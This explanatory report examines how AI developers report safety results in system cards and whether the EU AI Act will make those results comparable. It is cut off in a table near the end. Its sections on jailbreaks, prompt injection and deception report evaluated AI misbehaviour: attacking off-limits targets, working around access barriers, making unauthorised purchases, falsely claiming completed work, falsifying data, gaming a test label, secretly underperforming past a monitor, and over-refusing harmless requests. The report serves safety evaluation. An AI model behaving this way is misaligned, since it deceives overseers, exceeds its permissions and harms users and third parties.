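# Safety metrics in AI system cards and whether the EU AI Act will make them converge

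## What is a system card, and what would it mean for safety reporting to converge?

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes alongside a new model. It describes the model, reports the results of safety tests, lists the safeguards and explains the decision to release the model. The tests check, for example, whether the model could help someone build a weapon, or whether users can persuade it to answer requests it would normally refuse. Developers began publishing system cards voluntarily, and each still chooses its own tests, scoring methods and format, so an "attack success rate" can measure quite different things in two cards.

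The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, makes part of this reporting compulsory. Providers of the general models behind chatbots and coding agents must now document them and, for the most capable ones, assess and report severe risks. Providers of AI for sensitive uses such as hiring will later have to declare how accurate and robust their systems are. It is unclear whether these duties will make safety reports alike. That depends on what "alike" means and on who reads the reports, because much of what the law requires goes to a regulator and is not published.

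### From model cards to system cards

Model cards came before system cards. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of whom worked at Google, proposed that every released machine learning model come with a record of one or two pages. They presented the paper at a conference in January 2019. Their main worry was that models worked less well for some groups of people than for others. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that computer vision systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. The documentation for such systems, if there was any, gave buyers little warning of this.

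The proposed card had nine sections: model details, intended use, relevant factors (such as demographic groups or lighting conditions), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Developers were to report results for each group and for combinations of groups, so that a good average could not hide a bad result for, say, older women. Mitchell and colleagues wrote sample cards for two models, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments.

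Model cards were introduced so that people could compare models. Their creators noted that makers of electronic components publish datasheets on how a part performs under different test conditions, whereas machine learning had neither standard stress tests nor a standard format for reporting them. The model card mostly supplied the format. Developers still chose the metrics and test data, explained their choices, and could adapt even the headings. In practice, they often didn't follow even this loose format. *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for generating model cards, cites a 2024 analysis by Liang and colleagues of a large number of existing cards, which found that quality varied substantially and that the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete.

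Two pages are enough for a smile detector but not for a model that writes code, answers medical questions and gives advice on chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, dated 15 March 2023, runs to 100 pages. The system card takes up 60 of them, according to *GPT-4*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* explains in a footnote that it uses the term "system card" because its analysis often covers the whole system, including the rules for users, access controls and monitoring for abuse as well as the model itself. OpenAI credited earlier work on both model cards and system cards. The company engaged more than 50 outside experts, many of them to look for flaws by attacking the model, a practice known as red teaming. The card lists twelve areas of risk, including "hallucinations" (false or nonsensical statements), cybersecurity and the spread of weapons. It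 also compares GPT-4-early, which had minimal safety measures, with GPT-4-launch, the version for release.

The subject had shifted from whether a model works equally well for everyone to what people could do with it and whether anything would stop them. Comparison between developers had also disappeared. For instance, OpenAI reported that GPT-4-launch scored 19 percentage points higher than its latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding one type of hallucination and 29 points higher at avoiding another. These figures come from internal tests of OpenAI's own models. They are decent evidence of progress from one model to the next, but a reader in 2023 had no way to place a rival's model on the same scale.

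Developers use the titles "model card", "system card" and "risk report" inconsistently, so a document's contents are a better guide to its type than its title. Here, a model card describes a model, its test results and its limits. A system card covers the model as deployed, including its safeguards, and gives the reasons for releasing it. A risk report starts from a possible harm and uses test results and the developer's other knowledge to argue how large the risk is and whether it is acceptable. The EU's version of the risk report is the Model Report, which developers who sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice send to the regulator.

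### What the tests measure

Some safety tests, called capability evaluations, measure what a model can do. For example, OpenAI had the Alignment Research Center, an outside research group, make a preliminary check of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The check found that it probably could not yet. Such a failure is reassuring only to the extent that the testers tried hard to make the model succeed. This effort, which can involve better prompts, tools or extra training, is called elicitation. The version they test also matters, because a refusal can look like an inability. OpenAI often described the behaviour of GPT-4-early because that version showed the risks with few safety measures in place.

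Other tests, called propensity evaluations, measure what a model tends to do. For example, a model that can answer a question correctly may still give whatever answer the user seems to prefer, which is called sycophancy. To measure this, a tester can ask the same question several times, changing only the opinion the user expresses, and count how often the model's answer changes to match. The result depends heavily on which situations the tester picks, because a model may be sycophantic about users' poems but not about their tax returns.

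Other metrics measure how strong the safeguards are. For GPT-4, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to draw out forbidden content, such as hate speech or advice on self-harm, and used automatic classifiers and human analysis to judge how often the model produced it. When testers play attackers who disguise or rephrase requests, developers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker succeeds. They also report refusal rates, preferably for harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because a model that refused everything would be perfectly secure but useless.

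A single risk can involve all of these. Suppose a model can write a working exploit for a software flaw, almost never attacks anything unasked, and refuses 95% of requests for attack code. Its developer could truthfully report an alarming capability result, a reassuring propensity result and a middling safeguard result, all under "cybersecurity".

### The AI Act in outline

Most of the Act's reporting duties fall on the "provider". According to *Article 3* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether paid or free. The provider's location makes no difference. The Commission states in its published answers on the rules for general-purpose models that these apply to anyone who places such a model on the EU market, including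 companies based elsewhere.

The Act treats models and systems separately. A chatbot, for example, is a system that contains a model. A model becomes part of an AI system once someone adds other components, such as an interface, which the European Commission counts as a system component in its guidance on AI agents.

A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. A few of these models are also classed as having systemic risk, which brings extra duties. A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard changes as the technology does. Because this test is hard to apply directly, *Article 51* in the same edition presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities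 if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are elementary arithmetic steps. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk by decision, and can amend the threshold.

High-risk AI systems are a separate category from models with systemic risk, despite the similar names. The Act classifies a system as high-risk because of its purpose, not the capabilities or reach that give a model systemic risk. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, describes two ways a system can qualify. Either it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and needs a third-party assessment before sale, or its intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. According to the National Law Review, the listed areas include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement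 and critical infrastructure, and the regulated products include medical devices.

Both regimes can apply to one product. If a software firm builds a tool for ranking job applicants on another company's powerful chat model, the firm is responsible for the high-risk system and the model's developer for the model. A simple scoring program could also be high-risk under the law, even if it contains no general-purpose model.

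The duties take effect in stages. The dates below are from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which reflects amendments made in July 2026.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems with a use listed in Annex III |
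| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

Providers of general-purpose models had legal duties for a year before the Commission could begin enforcing them in August 2026. The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these models, can now request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, as Help Net Security reported in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists that deadline as unchanged by the amendments.

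The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses, which were due to apply in August 2026. One reason given in its preamble is that the technical standards, which would detail how providers can comply, were late. Systems already on the market when the new dates arrive will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

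### Four kinds of convergence

People who hope that regulation will make safety reports "comparable" can mean different things. Reports might come to cover the same risks, so that no developer skips cyberattacks or manipulation. They might share a format, with the same headings and tables in the same order. Developers might adopt the same measurement procedure, with the same test items, number of attempts, and rules for what counts as a failure. Or they might adopt the same acceptance threshold, the level of risk above which a developer will not release a model.

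Reports can cover the same risks in the same format and still differ in everything else. Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, both test whether their models will help an attacker with hacking and report the results in the same table format.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | Help with cyberattacks | Help with cyberattacks |
| Format | Attack success rate, limit, decision | Attack success rate, limit, decision |
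| Procedure | 500 harmful requests, one attempt at each | 100 harmful requests, ten attempts at each; one success is enough |
| Attack success rate | 4% | 20% |
| Developer's own limit | 5% | 10% |
| Decision | Release | Hold back and add safeguards |

Birch's model appears harder to break than Alder's, and its limit stricter, when both tests are put on the same scale. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10. On these assumptions, Alder's 4% per attempt would become about 34% on Birch's test, while Birch's 20% corresponds to only about 2.2% per attempt and its 10% limit to about 1%. A reader who skips the procedure will conclude instead that Birch's model is five times easier to break and that Birch tolerates twice as much risk.

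These assumptions don't hold for real system cards. Some requests are easier to get past a model than others, so repeated attempts at the same request tend to succeed or fail together, and a good attacker learns from each failure. Outsiders therefore cannot convert one developer's percentage into the other's. To compare the models, they would need the same test run on both, or at least the result of each attempt.

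Now suppose that Birch switches to Alder's procedure, scores 2.2%, and restates its limit as 1%. The measurements have converged, so anyone can see which model resists better, but Alder still releases the weaker model and Birch still holds back the stronger one. The developers disagree about how much risk to accept, and a better test will not settle that. It would be worse if both adopted a 5% limit but kept their separate tests, because they would appear to share a standard even though 5% would mean something different on each test.

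The EU's Code of Practice already treats these dimensions differently. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must examine a catalogue of specified systemic risks, which pushes them towards covering the same risks. They must also define measurable tiers of risk and decide what is acceptable, but each does this in its own framework, which is its written policy on severe risks. Alder and Birch therefore don't have to pick the same limit.

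Each kind of convergence can also happen for one audience but not another. System cards are public, whereas under the Code the Model Report goes to the AI Office, and signatories publish summaries of it only where necessary to reduce risk. General technical documentation follows a standard form, and providers give it on request to the AI Office or to companies that build on the model. The Code encourages but does not require them to publish it. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content, but that is not a safety result.

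So the AI Office could receive closely comparable reports while the public system cards stay as different as they are now. Developers could also copy one another's public tests for commercial reasons, regardless of the law. Researchers outside the Commission can directly observe only the public cards, and how similar those are is weak evidence about what the AI Office receives.

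## Which safety results do the leading developers publish?

In their public safety documents, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all report on whether their models could help with cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or both. They differ in which other subjects they cover, which kinds of document they spread the results over, and how much detail they give about the tests.

Most of the figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, which covers almost every kind of safety result and includes tests by outside organisations. TecAdmin's roundup of releases, *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), lists several newer models: Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic (9 November), three more Gemini 4 models from Google (10 to 18 November), and GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November).

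### One long card or several documents

OpenAI publishes its results on one long web page. The main sections run from refusals to cybersecurity safeguards, and appendices cover products that OpenAI released later in September. The company keeps editing the page. On 22 September it corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health test that it had misconfigured, and added results from updated versions of several behaviour tests. The page now has two figures for how often an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked an off-limits target in the same test: 55.4% in the main text and 59.6% in an appendix. Anyone quoting a system card should probably give the date and section as well as the number.

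This page gives only part of OpenAI's case for releasing the model. The section on safeguards summarises an internal Safeguards Report, which OpenAI's leadership used when deciding that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI keeps the full report private because some details could help attackers.

Anthropic also publishes system cards, but discusses overall risk in a separate report. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic refers readers to its August 2026 Risk Report for a discussion of its increased uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. Its cards also rely on earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, bases part of its safety argument on the model being no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk, meaning risk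 from the model's own unwanted behaviour. Readers also need the evidence on Fable 5 to check that argument.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, lists more than 50 cards on its *Model cards* index page, which describes them as simple, structured overviews. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) states that its purpose is to give "essential information", including limitations and safety performance. For severe risks, Google DeepMind publishes the full results in separate safety reports and summarises them in the cards. The report on Gemini 3 Pro, for example, explains how Google DeepMind used published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement to work out how the model might help someone cause mass harm. It also warns that its estimates of the harm are highly uncertain because there is so little historical data.

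Google's short cards can also refer readers to other short cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card, updated on 13 August 2026, refers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card, updated three weeks earlier, for more on the model's limitations and acceptable uses. This avoids repetition when new versions come out every few weeks, but makes each card harder to read on its own.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* combines a risk report with a system card. It starts with catastrophic risks and the evidence behind the launch decision, then covers content safety and general behaviour. Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable for chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control, where an AI system escapes human direction. For the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, Meta focused its assessment on the interface that lets outside developers build on the model. This interface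 gives users the most freedom, so Meta treats the results as a cautious upper limit on the added risk across all its products. Specifying the interface is helpful because the same model can be riskier in one product than in another. Meta has also promised that its reports will describe where its evaluations fell short.

xAI used both names for one document. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, has "System Card" in its title and "model card" in its introduction. The company tests safety-relevant behaviour under two headings, malicious use and loss of control. It then assesses whether the model has dangerous capabilities in three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; and harmful manipulation.

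Readers have begun to compare these documents by length. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator thezvi called OpenAI's card for that earlier model "stingy" beside Anthropic's much longer ones. Free Systems' *Model Cards* presents several developers' cards as trading cards so that readers can compare the safety evidence and spot gaps. But a long document can still leave out steps of its argument. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* proposes a better test, which is whether an outside reader can follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. OpenAI's card does well on this test in some areas and badly in others.

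### Refusals and over-refusals

OpenAI's main test of harmful requests, the Production Benchmarks, uses difficult conversations that resemble real ones from its products. OpenAI chose cases in which its existing models did not yet give ideal responses, so failure rates are much higher than in everyday use. The score is the share of cases in which the model's responses and actions stay within OpenAI's safety policies, so a model can pass by refusing or by giving a safe partial answer. OpenAI introduced this test because earlier models did so well on its standard one that the scores were of little use for measuring further progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, also includes new, harder tests of the model's safeguards.

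OpenAI warns that these scores are generally not comparable with those in its earlier cards, because its policies, graders and data change. Instead, it retests some older models and puts their results beside the new ones. As with GPT-4, the comparison covers only OpenAI's own models.

In OpenAI's own biology test, GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol but was also more likely to refuse harmless requests. It scored 0.998 out of 1 for responding safely to the most severe requests, up from 0.943. On dual-use requests, which could serve either research or an attack, the score rose from 0.911 to 0.970. The score for not refusing harmless requests fell from 0.989 to 0.978. If that score is the share of harmless requests the model doesn't refuse, GPT-6 Astra wrongly refuses about 2% of them, roughly twice the rate of GPT-5.6 Sol.

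SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found the same trade-off with its own test, BioTIER. With safeguards switched on, a version of GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. In the summary at the top of the card, OpenAI claims both safer handling of harmful requests and fewer unnecessary refusals. That may well be true of the broader set of requests behind the claim, but it isn't true of biology, which readers can learn only deep in the card.

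OpenAI's 0.998 is also far higher than SecureBio's 82.9%. SecureBio counted even answers that gave the user nothing of substance as refusals, so a stricter definition of refusal doesn't explain the gap. More likely, the two organisations chose different requests and disagreed about which biology requests are acceptable. The higher figure is evidence that GPT-6 Astra follows OpenAI's policy, but not that outside biosecurity experts would want the same policy.

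How often GPT-6 Astra refuses also depends on who is asking, so quoting a single refusal rate for it would make little sense. OpenAI gives vetted security professionals more freedom through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Under the standard safeguards, the model completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit (code that shows attackers could use a software flaw), compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks that test an organisation's defences, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

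OpenAI and Anthropic now also test how their models treat vulnerable users. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 includes evaluations of user wellbeing. OpenAI runs long conversations with simulated users on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and checks every response instead of just the last one. It also has tests for users under 18, covering subjects such as eating disorders and age-restricted goods.

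### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it would normally refuse. To test for known jailbreaks, OpenAI had other AI models write a fixed set of attacks, then counted how often each of its own models resisted. For severe biological requests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 98.2% of attacks, with a 95% confidence interval of 96.8% to 99.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 10.3%. For cybersecurity requests, Astra resisted 91.5% and Sol resisted 59.0%.

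OpenAI acknowledges that the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol exaggerates the improvement, because the attackers designed these prompts to defeat earlier models. To see whether its training worked only against familiar attacks, the company took half the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to generate training data. It also ran a second test in which attackers could read the model's answers and change tactics, and the model passed only if it withstood every attempt. GPT-6 Astra again did better than earlier models. All these tests left out the extra safeguards in the released product, so the product is probably harder to jailbreak than the results suggest.

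OpenAI suggests that over-refusal may partly explain some high jailbreak scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family.

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email. On OpenAI's internal test, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of these attacks and GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79%, so about one eighteenth as many succeeded against the newer model.

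An outside test found a smaller but still large improvement, roughly threefold instead of eighteenfold. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, used 1,810 selected attacks on models that write code, operate computers and use other tools. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The internal test used GPT-Red, the automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models to resist attacks, and averaged results over single queries. Gray Swan's result is probably the better guide to what a persistent attacker could do.

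OpenAI also hired four private organisations to look for jailbreaks in the full system. The testers could see at which stage a safeguard had blocked them, which ordinary users can't. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require an attack to get past the policies and leave the model capable enough to be useful to the attacker. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company then added protections against them. Those searches had access to the model's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, so they were harder to withstand than an outside attack. The four organisations' result is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out remaining serious jailbreaks.

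### False statements and bias

OpenAI tests its models for factual errors using real ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported one. It removes identifying details, has the new model answer, and measures how often the answer contains any error and how often it repeats the one the user reported. OpenAI charts the rates and reports that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. It warns that these conversations are unusually error-prone, so the rates don't show how often ChatGPT is wrong in general.

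The results on health are more detailed. HealthBench Professional is a public test of how well and safely a model answers questions from clinicians. Longer answers tend to score higher because they are more likely to include something the grader is looking for, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score by about 3.5 points, from 68.2 to 64.7. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 after the same adjustment. OpenAI publishes the original scores, the adjusted scores and the average lengths, so readers can check the penalty or ignore it.

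Bias between demographic groups was the main concern behind the original model cards, but the main sections of OpenAI's card contain no test for it.

### Deception and ignoring limits

Several of OpenAI's tests check whether a model respects limits when ignoring them would help it finish a task. One uses extremely hard hacking exercises from ExploitGym, an academic benchmark. OpenAI added an easier target as a trap, or honeypot, which the model has no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the honeypot in 55.4% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI built the test after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while working on exercises from this benchmark.

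GPT-6 Astra was less careful when the stakes were lower. When it met a barrier such as an "access denied" message during office work, it looked for a way around it in 19% of runs, down from 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another set of simulated workplaces, OpenAI found unwanted outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data, in 3.4% of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 18.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. With the default instructions, which tell the model when to ask for approval, the rates were 3.0% and 8.0%. GPT-6 Astra is safer either way, but the default instructions close much of the gap, and the second pair of figures is closer to what users will experience.

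OpenAI measures outright deception by looking for false claims in the model's final message, such as a claim to have checked code that it never checked. GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, OpenAI set a task that required a web search but made the search tool unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

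OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, with simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking, in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%). Because the tasks came from real work rather than tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, they are better evidence of how often such problems occur in practice, at least inside OpenAI. However, GPT-6 Astra was flagged more often than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

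The outside testers were more cautious about the improvement. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contained statements that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Apollo had only three days for its work, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

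The UK government's AI Security Institute found serious misbehaviour when it gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), the model attacked outside software projects, for example by trying to slip malicious code into them. This happened in only 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. The model often considered that the environment might be fake, so it's unclear what it would do in a real one. Still, the result makes the zero in OpenAI's honeypot test look much less reassuring. OpenAI published both results in the same card and deserves credit for including the worse one.

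OpenAI also published unfavourable results on whether people can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before answering. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor that could read only the reasoning caught the model less than 11% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to underperform in secret. The result weakens any argument that a low capability score proves a model is harmless, although it doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra underperforms in secret unprompted.

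According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*, Meta used PropensityBench for some of its behaviour tests of Muse Spark. Researchers from the university and the company Scale AI developed PropensityBench, which is public, so other developers can run it too.

### Dangerous capabilities

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its two main levels are High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and Critical if, for example, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

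The evidence for the High level comes mainly from four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. The largest has 322 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78% on it, while 36 human experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's threshold for this test is 31%, about the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. The model also exceeded OpenAI's threshold for a test that uses unpublished laboratory procedures (48.44% against 36.4%), but fell below the threshold for one that uses published procedures (41.36% against 54%).

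The result of the fourth test, which covers knowledge that people usually pick up only through experience, depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33%, below the 80% threshold, but it refused many of the questions. Because a refusal can hide knowledge, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, and that score is 90%. This adjustment raises the number of tests on which the model exceeds the threshold from two to three out of four. OpenAI's choice is cautious and clearly explained, but a developer that used only raw scores would report a less worrying result from the same answers.

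OpenAI ran four tests of biological prediction for the Critical level, and GPT-6 Astra stayed below the threshold on all of them. In one, it predicted how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, below the threshold of 0.600. OpenAI calls several of these thresholds preliminary and says they were difficult to set. It also retired an older test after finding that some versions of the model had used a label in the test's software to infer how many correct answers to expect.

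OpenAI's card comes closer to meeting Samadi's standard in biology than in any other area. A reader can follow the reasoning from the questions to the human scores, the threshold, the classification and the safeguards, and disagree at any step.

GPT-6 Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. This level means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from start to finish. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test based on known browser flaws, but OpenAI suspects that the model had seen some of those flaws in training. Supervised trials on real software provide stronger evidence. In one trial, the model took 29 hours to develop a working attack on a version of a widely used browser that lacked some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to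 the official release. In another, it broke through an operating system's protections within 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside security company that tests AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra completed 86 of the 226 challenges in its FrontierCyber suite, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the model solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. These results may be consistent with OpenAI's trials, in which the model had web access and could use up to 64 helper agents, but they mean that the Critical classification relies heavily on OpenAI's own demonstrations. Outsiders can't yet check those demonstrations because OpenAI is withholding the product names and technical details while the makers fix the flaws.

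OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's AI research ability on 41 real bugs from the company's own experiments, each of which had taken researchers hours or days to fix. The model scored 78.05%, equivalent to fixing 32 of the 41. OpenAI says this is below its indicative threshold for High but doesn't publish the threshold, so readers can't tell how close the model came.

Cybersecurity is also where the developers' tests overlap most. Anthropic and OpenAI both report results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers* reports ExploitGym scores of 54.8% for Google's model and 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra. This looks like the beginning of a shared measurement procedure, but OpenAI used a particular offline version of ExploitGym. It also replaced part of the grading in another public test, SEC-bench Pro, because it found the original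 grading inaccurate.

The developers agree less on which other dangers warrant a capability test. xAI assesses harmful manipulation, which is not one of the three categories in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI has a category for AI self-improvement, while Meta's and xAI's main lists have loss of control. These two categories overlap, since a model that can improve AI systems might also be harder to control, but a developer could test thoroughly for one and learn little about the other.

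### How much of the method is public

A reader needs at least eight details to interpret a safety score. The table shows which of these OpenAI gives for five of the tests above. The marks are based on the card's text and tables, not its charts.

| Detail | Known jailbreaks | Prompt injection (Gray Swan) | Honeypot | Virology questions | FrontierCyber (Irregular) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Absent | Stated | Absent | Stated | Absent |
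| Grader | Absent | Absent | Absent | Stated | Absent |
| Sample size and uncertainty | Partly stated | Partly stated | Absent | Partly stated | Partly stated |
| Model version and safeguard state | Stated | Stated | Stated | Partly stated | Partly stated |
| Elicitation | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Absent |
| Human baseline | Absent | Absent | Absent | Stated | Absent |
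| Outside tester | Absent | Stated | Absent | Partly stated | Stated |
| Acceptance threshold | Absent | Absent | Absent | Stated | Partly stated |

Some gaps are reasonable, since a human baseline, for instance, would mean little in a jailbreak test. "Partly stated" covers different situations. OpenAI gives confidence intervals but not the number of prompts for known jailbreaks, and the number of questions but no interval for the virology test. SecureBio wrote the virology questions, but OpenAI ran the test.

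The virology test is by far the best documented of the five, probably because OpenAI uses it to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI can still release a model that crosses it, but must apply stronger safeguards.

None of the three tests of safeguards and behaviour in the table has a stated pass mark. In these areas, OpenAI mostly argues that GPT-6 Astra does better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a weak standard if the older model behaved badly. Chain-of-thought monitoring is becoming less useful, and OpenAI promises not to accept further deterioration "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are well behaved, but it doesn't specify the limit.

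## Can numbers from two system cards be compared?

Numbers from two system cards usually can't be compared unless both developers ran nearly the same test. A developer makes at least seven choices in producing a safety percentage, and several of them can raise or lower the result by a large factor. Attack success rates are the clearest example, but most of the same problems affect refusal rates and tests of deception.

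### How a developer builds a safety metric

To measure the 4% attack success rate it reported for hacking requests, the invented developer Alder needed a set of requests that its model ought to refuse. It had to decide how hard the attackers would work. They might send fixed prompts, rewrite each prompt after a refusal, or use another AI model to search for wording that gets through. Alder also had to set the number of attempts at each request and choose a grader, which can be a person, a list of refusal phrases or a language model with written instructions. It had to choose whether to count requests, answers or conversations, since each can give a different percentage. It also had to pick a version of the model and decide which safeguards to leave on.

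In the usual calculation, Alder divides the number of requests for which the grader recorded at least one success by the total number of requests. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Microsoft researchers Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for comparing such rates. Both tests must be designed to measure the same quantity, and each must measure it accurately. The researchers give a medical analogy: if a trial compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, a larger sample wouldn't make the comparison fair.

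### Test cases

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) contains two failure rates for harassment that differ by a factor of more than 300. On OpenAI's deliberately difficult Production Benchmarks, GPT-5.5 broke the harassment policy in 17.8% of cases. On conversations that resemble ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of the model's turns might break it. The higher figure is useful for finding weaknesses, and the lower one for judging how often users will run into them. But if a rival with a similar model published only the lower kind of figure, its model would look hundreds of times safer to a reader who compared it with GPT-5.5's 17.8%.

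Sometimes the test cases are wrong. GPT-5.5's score for avoiding hateful content was 0.868, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate text with disallowed content, and its policy permits such translations. The table still shows the lower score, with a note. Chouldechova and colleagues found a worse case in a set of 160 "harmful" prompts that another research team had written to test compliance with AI companies' policies. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were fine. A model that answers such harmless prompts helpfully looks less safe on the test.

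The way a question is formatted can change a model's score. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an experiment in which small changes in prompt formatting moved one Llama 2 model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The experiment measured capability, so it is a reason to check safety tests for the same weakness but doesn't prove that they have it.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic changes its test cases between cards. For Claude Sonnet 5, it updated its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance to keep up with new forms of misuse.

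### Attempts and effort

Suppose two cards both report a 2% attack success rate with one attempt at each request. If every attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the formula used for Alder and Birch, 1 − (1 − 0.02)^*k* for *k* attempts, gives a success rate of 18.3% after ten attempts and 86.7% after 100. But a model that always answers one request in 50 and always refuses the rest would also have a 2% rate with one attempt, and its rate would stay at 2% however many times the requests were repeated.

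| How the weakness is spread | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
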